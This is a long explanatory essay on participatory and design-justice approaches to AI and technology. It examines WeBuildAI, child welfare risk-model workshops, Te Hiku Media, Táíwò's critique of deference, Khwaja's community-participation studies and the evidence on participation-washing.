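WeBuildAI gave people detailed influence over a much narrower question. 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh non-profit, sends volunteers to take surplus food from shops to organisations that feed people. A dispatcher chooses which organisation gets each donation. Choosing a nearby one saves the volunteer time, but one further away may serve a poorer neighbourhood.

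*WeBuildAI* (Lee et al., 2019) asked a food non-profit's donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff how they would decide who should receive food. Participants compared pairs of possible recipients that differed in things like distance, local poverty and how recently they had received food. The researchers used these answers to train a model of each person's preferences. Participants could also write their own scoring rules, and they chose whichever represented them better, the model or the rules.

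When a donation comes in, every participant's model ranks the possible recipients. The system combines the rankings using the Borda count, a voting method that gives a recipient one point for each rival ranked below it. With three food pantries, a model's first choice gets two points, its second gets one and its last gets none. The pantry with the most points goes to the top of the list. The staff's votes counted more than any other group's.

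Lee and colleagues tested the system on past donations. Compared with the dispatchers' actual decisions, its recommendations favoured poorer areas with worse access to food. They would not have sent volunteers noticeably further on average, which should encourage defenders of efficiency. But the test only compared recommendations, so it can't show whether anyone would have eaten better as a result.

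In WeBuildAI, organisations such as food pantries represented the people who eat the food, though principle 2 would put those people at the centre. Participants also had a say only in how to share out donations. In *Imagining new futures beyond predictive systems in child welfare*, Stapleton, Lee and colleagues (2022) place WeBuildAI among projects that consult people about specific technical decisions. Such consultation may be enough for sharing out free food, because hardly anyone would object to the service itself, but it would be much less adequate for a system that can lead to parents losing their children.

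### The families who questioned prediction itself

Child welfare agencies in the United States investigate reports of abuse and neglect and can take children from their parents. Many now use predictive risk models, which use government records to estimate how likely a family is to harm a child. Staff mostly use the scores to help decide which families to investigate. When Stapleton and colleagues published their study, agencies in at least seven states were using or introducing such models.

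The researchers held seven online workshops with 35 people who worked in the system or had been through it, including 14 parents. They explained how the models work, asked what an ideal system for protecting children would achieve, and then invited ideas for changing the models or the agencies. They drew on standpoint theory and Scandinavian participatory design and did not use the ten principles.

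Most participants opposed the models. Of the 32 who answered a survey, 19 disagreed that the models would lead to better outcomes, five agreed and eight were neutral. Twenty-six did not trust the agencies to make unbiased decisions, and only one did. Opinions were much the same before and after the workshops, so the researchers' presentation probably didn't cause the opposition.

Participants thought the models would extend a system that already punished families when it should have supported them. One mother said that after she called a domestic violence hotline, the agency investigated her and removed her child. Others explained that families who use public services have more contact with people who might report them, so some parents hide their problems instead of asking for help. A former foster child who now runs a private agency said that if a family had six open cases, the agency that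 opened them had failed to help the family six times, and that she couldn't judge the parents from that number.

Several people therefore wanted to use the data to evaluate agencies, caseworkers and foster homes instead of families. Others proposed a tool for people legally required to report suspected abuse, such as teachers. It would advise them when a family needed a service rather than a report. Many of the ideas involved no prediction, such as smaller caseloads, better training and changes to the reporting laws. Some wanted to give families the money that agencies spend on models and services. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, had paid the developers of its model more than $1 million. A caseworker in California pointed out that a mother on welfare might get $300 to $400 a month, while foster parents in her county got at least $1,000.

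The participants did not all agree. One thought that, with the right data, a model could reduce individual caseworkers' bias while larger reforms proceeded. All four participants in one workshop worked in the system and wanted to abolish it, but two of them would have kept the models. Several parents who were very critical of the agencies wanted to shrink and reform them rather than abolish them.

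Stapleton and colleagues conclude that agencies should not use the models at all. Their study is good evidence of what a group of experienced critics thinks, but weaker evidence for such a general conclusion. They recruited through their own contacts and an organisation for affected parents, which probably attracted people with strong views. More importantly, they excluded anyone under 18 and heard from only one former foster child and one adoptee. A wrong score can lead an agency to remove a child from a good home or leave a child in a dangerous one, and people who were left in dangerous homes as children may feel differently about prediction.

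Some participants also distrusted the researchers. One suspected that the models' inventors were running the study to learn what critics would say and prepare their answers. No agency had funded or commissioned the study, but the suspicion had some basis because one of the researchers, Alexandra Chouldechova, had earlier studied a child welfare model with one of its developers.

Chouldechova had also taken part in an earlier study, which used workshops held in partnership with an agency to ask families and staff about particular design choices. That study recommended greater transparency and better communication. Stapleton and colleagues were free to ask whether the models should exist, but they admit that no agency had any reason to listen to them, so their work may have shifted less power than the earlier study did. They recommend working with community groups that can put pressure on agencies.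 In St Paul, Minnesota, organised opposition by parents and teachers blocked an algorithm that would have rated children's risk of ending up in the juvenile justice system.

### How the projects measure up

The table applies four of the principles to each project. The ratings are judgements, because none of the principles comes with a test.

| Project | 2: Affected people at the centre | 5: Designer as facilitator | 8: Community control | 10: Existing practice first |
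|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminicide alerts | Yes, through activists; weaker at first for those tracking Black and Indigenous women | Mostly; activists rejected full automation | No; universities run the system | Yes |
| News labelling workshops | Yes, through activists and journalists | Mostly; researchers set the pay and drafted the first list | Partly; participants shape the labels and future uses | Yes |
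| Te Hiku Media | Yes | Yes; the community's own broadcaster leads | Yes | Yes; it began with the archive |
| TybyrIA | Yes | Yes; the affected organisation built it | Yes, but anyone can reuse the model | Partly; it speeds up reading by hand |
| WeBuildAI | Partly; organisations stood in for people who eat the food | Partly; researchers chose the voting method | Partly; participants influence one decision | Yes; it builds on the dispatchers' work |
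| Child welfare workshops | Parents and workers, but no children | Yes; participants could reject the whole idea | No; agencies keep control | Yes; many proposals need no new technology |

Principle 10 seems easiest to meet, perhaps because people who already do a job are the obvious ones to ask about a tool for it. Principle 8 is the hardest, and only the two organisations that employed their own technologists clearly satisfy it. Where a university supplied the skills, it usually kept control of the servers or the final decisions, even when its researchers wanted to share power. A funder who cares about community control might therefore do more good by paying for a programmer at an activist group than for another round of workshops.

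### What general-purpose models change

Unlike the early classifiers, a current general-purpose language model can judge whether a news story fits a written definition of feminicide without first learning from 400 labelled articles. This could give activists more control over the definition. A group that tracks killings of trans women could write its own and revise it in an afternoon, instead of waiting for a university to train a special model.

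The group would then depend on whoever supplies the general model. A company can raise its prices, withdraw a version or block violent content that activists need to read. A model that the group can download and run itself avoids much of this, but somebody has to pay for the computer and keep it working. Either way, the group still needs articles whose labels its members agree on, so that it can check whether a model applies their definition properly.

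In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a general speech recognition system trained on 680,000 hours of audio from the internet. In *OpenAI's Whisper is Another Case Study in Colonisation* (2023), Keoni Mahelona and colleagues at the broadcaster Te Hiku pointed out that the training data included 1,381 hours of Māori, several times what Te Hiku's volunteers had recorded in 2018. They asked where the Māori audio had come from and who had given permission. A licence protects a community's own recordings, but it can't stop a company from training on other recordings of the same language. If a general system comes to transcribe Māori as well as Te Hiku's does, learners will benefit, but Te Hiku will lose some of the bargaining power that comes from having the only good system.

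Aditi Pillai takes this concern further in Bot Populi's *From Pipe Dream to Pipelines* (October 2026), arguing that feminist AI in poorer countries has to extend beyond datasets and models to computing power, cloud services, energy and trade law. By that standard, even Te Hiku has only partial control, because it relies on Nvidia's tools. The standard may be too demanding, since almost no national government meets it either. Communities can own simpler infrastructure more completely. APC's *Tech on communities' terms* reports that residents of Cherán, an Indigenous town in Mexico that has governed itself since an uprising in 2011, are developing their own radio and a community intranet to counter smear campaigns.

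Better models would also not solve the feminicide project's hardest problems. No model can find a death in the news if no journalist reported it. The activists who turned down full automation did so because they wanted a person to read about each woman and decide how to record her death, not because the software made too many mistakes.

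## Whether lived experience is expertise, and who speaks for a community

The activists who turned down full automation knew their own work better than the researchers did, but that didn't make them experts on training a classifier. Principle 6 doesn't distinguish between these kinds of knowledge. Its statement that everyone is an expert "based on their own lived experience" can mean that people are experts on what has happened to them, on what they need, or on what will work. A supporter defending the first claim may not disagree with a critic attacking the third.

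### Experts on what?

People are most reliable about what has happened to them. A claimant who had a broken wrist when she filled in an insurer's form knows which parts hurt to complete and where she nearly gave up. In *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock calls such experience "nontransferable" and quotes the design theorist D. E. Wittkower, who says that imagining what other people's lives are like is "no substitute for robust engagement" with those people. But people may not know why something happened to them. Costanza-Chock knew that airport scanners kept raising an alarm and had to infer the reason.

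In its 2017 zine, the Design Justice Network made the modest claim that everyone is an expert "in their own experiences". It added in the same passage that community members "already know what they need", which is harder to defend. The claimant knows that she needs money by Friday, but she may not know whether a faster form, a cash advance or a different insurer would help her most, because that depends on options she has never had.

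Knowing what will work is even harder, because it requires predicting how other people and machines will behave. A claimant can learn little from her own life about how a million policyholders will respond to a new form. Professionals are often bad at this too, as Microsoft's staff showed when they tried to guess the results of experiments. The limits of lived experience are therefore a reason to test everyone's ideas rather than let designers decide alone.

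### Wanting less after years of having less

People who have gone without for a long time often stop asking for more. Philosophers call the result adaptive preferences. A woman whose insurer has refused her last three claims may ask only for a quicker refusal, so that she can start borrowing money sooner. A designer who treats that request as a full account of her needs will build a system that refuses her claims faster but does nothing to help her get them paid.

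The idea is easy to abuse, because a designer can dismiss any inconvenient wish as a product of hardship. Research on disability simulation suggests that non-disabled people are often wrong when they assume that a contented wheelchair user has merely got used to a bad life.

A fairer check is to let people try alternatives and then ask them again. If the woman has seen an insurer pay similar claims and still wants only a quick answer, the designer has little basis for overruling her. This check works for forms and playgrounds, but it is little help in testing wishes that would change only after years of living differently.

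### Táíwò's objection to deference

In *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò describes a phone call with Helen, a freelance journalist who had dropped a story because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black" and who offered him her notes. Táíwò is Black, but he was also a professor, and he hadn't grown up in the kind of poor, segregated neighbourhood she had in mind. Neither of them had the experience the story needed. If he had grown up in such a neighbourhood, he writes, they probably wouldn't have been on the phone together.

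Táíwò argues that people get into the rooms where others make decisions or set the agenda through schools, jobs and visas, which filter out the people whom injustice hurts most. Some of those people are in prison, and many have no internet access. The members of an oppressed group who do get in therefore tend to differ from the rest of the group in ways that matter. Táíwò uses his own family as an example. US immigration law favoured skilled workers after 1965, which helped his Nigerian parents settle in the country. Their income and education helped him get into advanced classes at school, which in turn helped him get into university.

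If everyone in the room then defers to whoever belongs to the affected group, power goes to that group's better-off members. Táíwò calls this elite capture, meaning that the most advantaged people in a group control its agenda and resources. It can happen even when people mean well, as Helen did, and as a designer may when handing every decision to the one disabled person on the team.

A design workshop can overrepresent the better-off members of a community even when everyone in the room is directly affected. Suppose 1,000 people claim a benefit, and 100 of them have degrees and flexible jobs. If 30% of those 100 attend but only 2% of the other 900 do, the room will hold 30 people from the better-off group and 18 from everybody else. The better-off group will then be a majority in the workshop, though it makes up only a tenth of claimants, and a designer who goes with the majority will be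 following that group.

Táíwò also objects that deference gives the people who practise it an excuse to leave hard choices to others, and protects them from blame if those choices turn out badly. A designer can say that the community chose the plan, even if three people chose it from a list the designer wrote. The people who receive the deference must then bear a responsibility that everyone ought to share. Táíwò doubts that suffering prepares them for it, writing that "oppression is not a prep school". He thinks pain damages people more often than it teaches them, though he presents this as a conviction, not something he can prove.

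Táíwò gives no figures on how often deference leads to elite capture, but his point about selection is hard to deny. The activists who changed AIDS drug trials were mostly well-educated white men, yet they won changes that helped other patients, so a group's better-off members can sometimes serve the rest of it. Táíwò accepts this, and also that deferring is often better than what people did before, but he objects to treating deference as a general rule.

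The 2018 wording of principle 2 avoids Helen's mistake because it favours people who are "directly impacted", and by that test neither she nor Táíwò had a special claim to the story. The 2017 wording, which favoured the "most marginalized", made it easier to pick someone by social category. Neither version deals with the benefit claimants who never come to the workshop.

### Finding the lead in Flint

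Táíwò would rather people build new rooms than change who speaks in the existing ones. His example is Flint, Michigan, which switched its water supply to a local river in April 2014. Within a month, residents reported discoloured water with an alarming smell. The state's environment department, which had fifty trained scientists, insisted the water was safe. It later produced a report that put lead levels within the legal limit by leaving out two contaminated samples.

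Residents handed out sampling kits to their neighbours and worked with outside scientists who had laboratories. Together they showed that the official report was false. The state eventually agreed to a $600 million settlement for affected families. Many of the residents were Black, as was the emergency manager who oversaw the switch, but sharing an identity with officials hadn't protected them.

Flint residents knew from experience how their water smelled, but they needed a laboratory to find the lead in it. Flint is a less clear argument against deference, because officials had not deferred to residents. If they had in 2014, they might have tested the water properly. Táíwò's criticism of deference applies better to sympathetic professionals who listen respectfully and then do little else.

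### How standpoint theorists and design justice writers reply

Standpoint theorists can accept most of this. Jacobin's *Oppression Is Not a Prep School* (2022) introduces Táíwò's view as defending an older standpoint theory, rooted in Marxism and the women's movement, against the habits that have grown up around it. Táíwò cites the philosopher Briana Toole, who argues that a person's social position only puts them in a position to know. They gain an advantage in knowledge through deliberate effort, such as the consciousness-raising groups in which women compared their experiences.

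For example, a claimant who gets one refusal may blame herself. If thirty claimants compare their letters, they may notice that the insurer refused all of them over the same unticked box. None of them could have learned that from her own letter. Collins's warning that every standpoint is partial still applies, because thirty people who were refused may know nothing about the claims the insurer paid.

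On this view, principle 6 is too broad. If lived experience makes everyone an expert, then the insurer's chief executive is one too, and the reason to listen to the claimants first has to come from principle 2.

On the question of who speaks for a community, Costanza-Chock's *Design Justice* recommends working with community organisations that marginalised people lead and can hold to account. This is better than looking for an individual with the right background. If lived experience really is nontransferable, the head of a tenants' union can't have every tenant's experience any more than a designer can. She can still speak for the tenants because they elected her and can vote her out.

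Many community organisations have no voting members and answer to a board and funders. Tenants without a union have no representative to send. A designer should at least ask how an organisation's leaders get their posts and how they can lose them.

Representation can also fail during a meeting. Costanza-Chock, drawing on the philosopher Peter Asaro, notes that workers may not speak frankly in front of their managers, and that professional designers can easily steer a discussion. Managers and unions have often undervalued jobs that women traditionally do, so the women who do them may have less say in the design. Meeting with groups separately can help. The architects at Jemez Pueblo, for example, held separate meetings with elders and with students.

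### When affected people disagree

The word "expert" is misleading when people disagree about what they need. If two engineers disagree about whether a bridge will stand, one of them is wrong, but a resident who needs a park for football and another who needs somewhere quiet to sit may both be right. Learning more about the residents' lives won't settle their disagreement, so they need a fair way to decide.

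The method of deciding can change the result a great deal. In *How does delegating decisions to communities affect the provision and use…*, Madajewicz, Tompsett and Habib (2021) randomly assigned villages in rural Bangladesh to three ways of making decisions about providing safe drinking water. In some villages, the organisation providing the water made the decisions. In others, villagers organised themselves however they liked. In the rest, villagers had to make every decision unanimously, at a meeting with rules about attendance.

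All three arrangements improved access to safe water. Under the unanimity rule, use of safe water rose by about 80% relative to villages where the provider decided. Villages that organised themselves freely did not have this advantage, apparently because local elites had more influence there. This is good evidence both for letting communities decide and for Táíwò's worry about who makes the decisions.

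Requiring unanimity is suitable for a decision about a well, because almost everyone wants a well. It would be much less suitable for a dispute between tenants and landlords, since any landlord could veto a change. Costanza-Chock's rule of siding with those who stand to be harmed most would be more useful there, but it requires a judgement about harm that the parties may dispute.

### People who can't attend

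Some affected people can't take part in meetings. Prisoners can't leave to attend, babies can't speak, and online workshops exclude anyone without an internet connection. Future generations are the extreme case, such as children not yet born who will live with the result if a village's pumps dry out its wetland within twenty years. Principle 2 arguably covers them, but they can't yet voice their views and have no lived experience to make them experts.

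People who can't take part in a design process, such as future generations, need somebody else to represent them. Costanza-Chock criticises "stand-in" methods, including invented personas, focus groups and much ethnographic research, when designers use them in place of people who could have taken part. For people who can't, a stand-in may be the best option. Since 2016, for example, Wales has had a commissioner for future generations who advises public bodies but can't overrule them.

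A good representative of the unborn villagers would need to know how fast the water table is falling, which takes a hydrologist's knowledge. Professional expertise therefore matters most where the affected people are absent, but that is also where a representative who serves them badly is most likely to go unnoticed.

### Khwaja's study in northern Pakistan

The best-known evidence about which decisions communities should make comes from Baltistan, a mountainous region of Pakistan. In *Is Increasing Community Participation Always a Good Thing?*, the economist Asim Khwaja (2004) found that community participation in non-technical decisions, such as which type of project to build and the rules for using it, improved projects. Participation in technical decisions, such as a project's design and scale, harmed them.

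Khwaja (2009), in *Can good projects succeed in bad communities?*, surveyed 132 projects in 99 communities, including irrigation channels, flood defences and small hydroelectric plants. Outside agencies had started all the projects, but only the communities maintained them. Each project's score, roughly out of 100, combined its physical condition, how well it still served its purpose, and how much of the necessary upkeep people did. The ratings came from residents, interviewers and engineers.

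In 33 communities, Khwaja could compare two projects that the same people looked after. Otherwise, well-organised communities might both take part more and maintain things better, which would make participation look more useful than it is. The table shows how the score changed with each rise of ten percentage points in participation:

| Type of decision | Comparing projects within a community (64 projects) | Comparing all 132 projects |
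|---|---|---|
| Non-technical | +5.5 points | +3.0 points |
| Technical | −3.8 points | −1.8 points |

The within-community estimates are less prone to misleading comparisons, but they are imprecise. If participation had no effect, estimates this large would still occur by chance 5 to 10 percent of the time. When Khwaja also accounted for outside funding and faults in the original construction, the estimates stayed in the same direction but were no longer statistically significant.

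People might also remember taking part in successful projects and forget their part in failures. Khwaja checked whether residents who rated a project more highly than their neighbours did also reported more participation, and found almost no correlation. Such a bias would in any case have made the harmful effect harder to find. But he did not assign participation at random, so villagers may have become involved in technical decisions where the agency's engineers were already doing a poor job.

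In *Community Participation and Water Supply Sustainability*, Marks, Komives and Davis (2014) found a similar split in a larger survey, which covered hand pumps in 200 communities in Ghana. Where 80% of households had helped to make technical decisions, such as where to drill, the odds that a pump's platform was in good condition were 80% lower than where 40% had. Platforms tended to be in better condition where households had been more involved in management decisions. Neither kind of involvement was clearly related to whether the pumps worked, perhaps because nearly all of them did. Marks and colleagues warn that people were recalling events from years earlier, and that having a good pump may have led them to remember the planning more favourably.

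### Why technical participation might do harm

Khwaja's explanation draws on economic theories of ownership. Whoever has the most to contribute to a decision should control it, because people put in more effort when they have more influence over the result. If villagers gain influence over the design of a channel, the agency's engineers lose some and may then work less hard on it. By the same theory, villagers should have more control over the rules for sharing water, where their effort and knowledge matter more. Villagers' lack of engineering knowledge is a less complete explanation, because they could ask an engineer.

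Villagers also had technical knowledge. Khwaja combined residents' ratings with those of engineers partly because an engineer might mark down a channel for lacking a cement repair, while residents might know that the water pressure was low enough for mud and stones to be sufficient. A designer can use knowledge like this without handing every technical decision to residents.

The quality of participation may matter too. In *Buying Consent*, Bano draws on fieldwork with the Orangi Pilot Project in Pakistan, where participation grew from within the community. She argues that donors who can buy people's consent weaken a community's capacity for real negotiation. All of Khwaja's projects began with outside agencies, so his results may apply less to communities that are used to bargaining with experts.

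Khwaja also found that participation seemed to help less in communities with more unequal landholdings, perhaps because it was less representative there, though he calls such results tentative. Encouragingly for principle 10, extensions of existing projects scored about 42 points higher than new projects, possibly because people had already worked out how to look after the existing ones.

### From irrigation channels to software

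If the insurer applied Khwaja's result to its app, claimants would decide whether there should be an app, who must be able to use it, and when a person should take over from the software. Engineers would choose the database and the encryption. That seems sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect. The average community in Baltistan had about 59 households, and they maintained the channel themselves. A claims app may have a million users, none of whom can repair it, so an insurer can't learn much from a measure of local upkeep.

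The line between technical and non-technical decisions is also harder to draw in software. The threshold in the feminicide alerts determines how many deaths activists might miss in order to read less, so setting it isn't a purely technical decision. Neither is choosing the fairness test for a court's risk score. Engineers can explain what each option would do, but their training gives them no special authority over which result is better. Many decisions need to be split, with affected people choosing the goal and engineers choosing how to reach it.

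Affected people can also improve the means, as activists did when they helped fix the feminicide models. They didn't have to take over the engineering, so this doesn't contradict Khwaja.

### Do the principles depend on their politics?

A person could accept all of this evidence and still refuse to sign the principles. Principle 1 commits signatories to seek liberation from "exploitative and oppressive systems", and people disagree about which systems those are. Costanza-Chock urges designers to counter white supremacy, capitalism, ableism, settler colonialism and "cisheteropatriarchy", meaning the dominance of straight men who aren't trans. A designer who thinks markets have lifted more people out of poverty than anything else can't share all of those aims.

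The objection is most serious when affected people reject the theory. Suppose some street traders want a payment app so that they can expand and hire staff. Under Principle 6, the designer should believe them about what they need. But a designer committed to opposing capitalism might conclude that the traders have absorbed the values of an oppressive system. A designer who discounts their wishes whenever they disagree with the theory isn't treating them as experts.

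Some sympathetic researchers have a related worry about data justice, a neighbouring field that studies justice in how institutions collect and use data. *Advancing Data Justice Research and Practice*, a 2022 review by Leslie, Katell and colleagues, shares much of the field's politics but criticises its early work for relying on Western ideas of justice and neglecting traditions such as Ubuntu, an African philosophy that understands people through their relationships with one another. It concludes that what counts as data justice depends on the context. A list of oppressive systems from North America may therefore be a poor guide elsewhere. Caste, for example, isn't on Costanza-Chock's list, though the matrix of domination has room for it.

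Designers can use much of the method without accepting the theory. Whatever their politics, they can consult affected people early, judge a design by its results, share tools and look for what already works. Denver's planners, for example, didn't need a view on capitalism to learn that local shops gave credit. Without the theory, though, principle 1 loses much of its content, and designers have less reason to refuse a profitable system that works as intended.

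People can have other reasons for giving priority to those who are worst off. A utilitarian can argue that losing $100 hurts a poor person more than a rich one, and many religions teach a duty to the poor. A conservative church and a socialist cooperative could therefore run much the same design process while disagreeing about capitalism.

Defenders such as Costanza-Chock reply that there is no neutral version, because every design puts some people's needs first. They can add that someone who drops the theory will fix one scanner or form at a time without asking why the same people keep faring worst.

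This is a good answer to a company that claims to have no politics, but a weaker one to someone who openly holds different politics, because the fact that every design favours somebody doesn't show whom it should favour. Costanza-Chock also cites the anthropologist Arturo Escobar, who takes up the Zapatista idea of "a world where many worlds fit". That idea would leave more room for communities to follow their own values, including values the network's members dislike.

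### What evidence would settle the matter

Researchers could test how well people predict what will work. Before a benefits agency introduces a new form, researchers could ask claimants, caseworkers and designers which of two versions will get people paid sooner, and then try both. Repeating this over many changes would show which group predicts best, and on which kinds of question.

A larger experiment could test who should decide. Researchers might randomly assign 200 benefit offices to three arrangements: designers decide everything after interviewing claimants, claimants choose the goals and designers choose the technical means, or claimants choose both. Within each arrangement, half the offices could select claimants for the interviews or panels by lottery, and half could take volunteers.

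The most important outcome would be how long the worst-served claimants wait for their money, including those who never came to a meeting. If Khwaja's finding applies to software, offices where claimants choose the goals and designers choose how to meet them should do best. If Táíwò is right about selection, choosing participants by lottery should help absent claimants more than calling for volunteers does. Neither result would show whose wishes should prevail when residents want different things, as when one wants to play football in the park and another wants to sit there in peace.

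## Whether participation moves power or only lends approval

A benefits agency could choose a panel of claimants by lottery, listen to them carefully, and then introduce the form it had already planned. The claimants' knowledge would not have affected anyone's payments, but the agency could now say that claimants had helped design the form, which would make it harder for people who disliked it to object. Critics of participation believe this happens often, while its defenders reply that a limited say is better than none.

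### Unpaid work and borrowed approval

In *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) warned researchers against "participation-washing", in which an organisation uses people's involvement to make a system look fairer than it is. They objected partly because machine learning already depends on a great deal of unpaid work. Researchers built ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled pictures that helped launch modern image recognition, with photographs from the open web. Drivers supply traffic data for Google Maps, and people who pick out photographs to prove they are human are also labelling them. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, offer an alternative, and pay people who choose to do such work.

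A driver who gets a free map in return may not feel exploited, and she participates in its design only in a loose sense. The complaint is stronger when people contribute ideas. In *Directions for Future Work*, the last chapter of *Design Justice*, Costanza-Chock gives the example of factory workers who find a more efficient way to assemble a product. The owners usually keep the gains, while the workers have to produce more or lose their jobs to automation.

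Sloane and colleagues also object to using participation to gain approval. Some cities require workshops with residents before they approve a building project. A developer needs the workshops to take place but doesn't need them to change anything. International development agencies likewise saw participation as a way to overcome local resistance to their schemes.

Managers can borrow the language of justice for similar purposes. In the Design Justice Network's *Principles at Work* (2022), the design researcher M Strickland recalls two bosses who defended distressing interviews by saying it was important to "lean into discomfort". Activists normally say this to people with power, but the bosses were using it about the people being interviewed.

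Sloane and colleagues still support participation, in the form of long partnerships that benefit everyone involved, and they name design justice as one way to build them. But they suggest that inside a company design justice is almost "an oxymoron", because they think machine-learning products make money by extracting people's data and labour. Someone with a more favourable view of markets needn't accept that conclusion. Their examples also can't show how common participation-washing is, which would require counting cases.

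### What people get to decide in AI projects

Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023), in *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, examined 80 research papers that described the use of participatory methods to design an AI system, and interviewed 12 of the researchers. They used a scale that runs from consulting people, through including them in discussions and collaborating on designs, to letting them own the whole process. Most projects were near the consulting end:

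| What happened in the project | Papers out of 80 |
|---|---|
| Participants helped to shape the user interface | 80 |
| Project leaders chose the participants | 74 |
| Researchers met the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Participants helped to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Participants had a say in the model, such as its features or thresholds | 8 |
| Community members took part from start to finish | 3 |
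| Participants could rule out using AI | 0 |

The zero partly reflects how Delgado and colleagues chose the papers. If participants had talked a team out of using AI, there would have been no AI system to describe, and the project probably wouldn't be among the 80. The choice of papers explains the other figures less easily. A car insurer that asked claimants about the buttons in its app, but not about how the software flags suspected fraud, would resemble these projects.

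Many of the researchers had wanted to do more, but managers had set targets before the work began, grants ran out, and universities rewarded quick publication. One researcher in industry admitted, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", but thought this was better than nothing. Another said the team had started with the people it could easily contact and left out those it most wanted to help.

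Other projects may have a similar bias. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a review of how participatory AI projects recruit people, lists 24 papers that involved people who use a system to make decisions, but only 14 that involved the people those decisions are about. In child welfare, for example, that would mean hearing from caseworkers more often than from parents, whereas a project following Principle 2 would start with the parents.

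A newer survey, Mushkani's *Voices in the Loop* (2026), seems more encouraging. It catalogued 131 projects and classed 39 as community-led, more than any other type. People helped define the problem in 85 projects and took part in governance in 72. But Mushkani included a project only if public documents described a way for people to influence decisions, which would exclude many of the 80 papers in the earlier survey. He found the documents mainly through English and German sources, and he warns that the catalogue is not a census.

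Both surveys found little participation in building the model itself. Only 16 of Mushkani's 131 projects documented participation in training a model, and nine in developing one, similar to the eight in 80 that Delgado and colleagues found. It seems people can fairly often discuss what a system is for or how well it works, but seldom how it reaches its answers.

According to *The urban right to AI* (2026), people tend to experience participation as a token gesture when it begins after an organisation has settled the goals and the data. The paper proposes an enforceable right to take part, because an organisation can withdraw an invitation whenever participation becomes inconvenient.

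### What workshops ask of people

Even a careful workshop can burden the people it is supposed to help. In *Deconstructing Community-Based Collaborative Design*, Harrington, Erete and Piper (2019) critiqued workshops they had run in Chicago. In one series, 13 older Black adults, all with incomes below $20,000, met five times to discuss health. In the other, 55 residents of two underserved neighbourhoods attended one of two three-hour sessions about the city's technology.

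Many residents distrusted the researchers from the start. One recalled a time when Northwestern University, which ran the health workshops, "would use us for studies but we couldn't get medical help". Others described researchers who collected their data and never contacted them again, which Harrington and colleagues call research abandonment.

Some of the older residents also worried that if they complained too much about problems such as mould in the carpets, the building's managers might not renew their leases. Under Principle 6, what they knew about the mould counts as expertise, but a designer who asks for it takes none of the risk of speaking up.

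Some participants also found the markers and coloured pencils used in the activities belittling, and one compared the exercise to an "elementary school assignment". Designers often tell people to brainstorm as if money were no object, but this made little sense to residents whose main obstacle was a lack of money. The residents wanted something they could use, and they drafted a petition to the housing authorities.

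The workshops did some good. Harrington and colleagues paid the older residents, changed the activities each week in response to their feedback, and reported that the residents felt more able to improve health in their community. After the sessions on city technology, the lead researcher used the findings to argue for a yearly grant for small community-led non-profits, and joined the board of the grant committee. A grant that these non-profits can spend is better evidence that power has shifted than residents feeling empowered at the end of a session.

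These are researchers' reflections on their own work in one city, with no comparison group. But the researchers had more reason to report success than failure, and they had prepared unusually well. Some of them had volunteered at the senior centre for months beforehand. A company that sends strangers for an afternoon is unlikely to do better. In *Reframing Participation*, Villari and Scupelli (2026) similarly conclude from newer projects on subjects such as migration and prison that inclusion takes lasting commitments as well as representation and access.

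### What development projects achieved

Most AI projects that use participation are too recent to show its long-term effects, but development agencies have a longer record. In *Does Participation Improve Performance?*, Isham, Narayan and Pritchett (1995) analysed 121 rural water projects and concluded that greater participation by the people receiving the water was a direct cause of better results.

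Isham and colleagues considered whether evaluators who saw a working pump might have assumed that villagers had been involved, and whether villagers might have joined in because a project was already going well. They found no sign that impressions of success had strongly inflated the results. They also used statistical methods, the timing of the projects and case studies to argue that participation led to success and not the reverse. Khwaja's later work in Pakistan complicates their conclusion, since participation there helped with some decisions and seemed to harm others.

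The World Bank invested $85 billion in local participatory projects over about ten years, according to its *When do Participatory Development Projects Work?* (2012). In *Localizing Development*, Bank economists Ghazala Mansuri and Vijayendra Rao reviewed almost 500 studies of such projects and of the transfer of power to local governments.

They found modest benefits. Community involvement somewhat improved the quality of infrastructure, and in the few studies that made the comparison, community-managed projects were better than those run by government departments. Community health groups achieved almost nothing by themselves, but when governments also provided trained staff or better clinics, involving the community reduced deaths among mothers and infants more than the staff or clinics did alone. The projects had little effect on income poverty.

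Participants tended to be richer, better educated, male and well connected, and spending usually followed the preferences of local elites. Evidence from many countries therefore supports Táíwò's worry about elite capture. Project rules could make elite capture worse. Large sums attracted better-off residents, competitive applications could shut out the weakest communities, and requiring people to pay part of the cost tended to exclude the poorest.

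Getting more people to a meeting doesn't necessarily give them more influence. In a randomised experiment in Kenya (Sheely 2015), an environmental organisation encouraged people to attend a local government planning meeting. Attendance rose sharply, but the government became no more likely to adopt the projects that citizens requested or the organisation preferred. Sheely concludes that elites can adapt to greater participation and keep control. By contrast, the unanimity rule that worked well in Bangladeshi villages gave each participant the power to block a decision. These are only two experiments, on different problems, but they suggest that the rules for making a decision matter more than the number of people who attend.

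Mansuri and Rao also found that formal power can help disadvantaged groups. In India, reserving seats on village councils for women and disadvantaged groups generally moved decisions towards their interests. Women who had held a reserved seat were also more likely to run for an unreserved one later. Rao recommends a "sandwich" of participation from below and supervision from above. Community control may therefore need an outside authority to keep local elites in check.

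Mansuri and Rao's review focused on participation that governments and donors induce, and left out movements that people organise for themselves, such as ACT UP. Its evidence therefore applies better to a company that invites people to a workshop than to activists who force their way into one.

Mansuri and Rao found that people tend to be more satisfied with a decision they took part in, even when taking part didn't change the result. They find this heartening, because it suggests that people value having a say for its own sake. But the finding also supports the other side of the dispute, because an agency could win approval for a bad plan by holding a meeting and ignoring what people say there. The researcher who offered people two hours said this was better than nothing, which is true only if those two hours don't weaken pressure that would otherwise have led to a larger change.

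Agreement at a meeting is also weak evidence. The few studies of facilitators found that they strongly influence what participants say they want, often because participants say what they think the facilitator wants to hear.

### One model and no single community

The people who use a village well can meet to discuss it. A foundation model, a general-purpose AI model that other developers adapt for particular tasks, might help a teacher plan lessons, a nurse write notes and a bank answer complaints. Nobody can list in advance everyone it will affect, and those people have no common situation to discuss.

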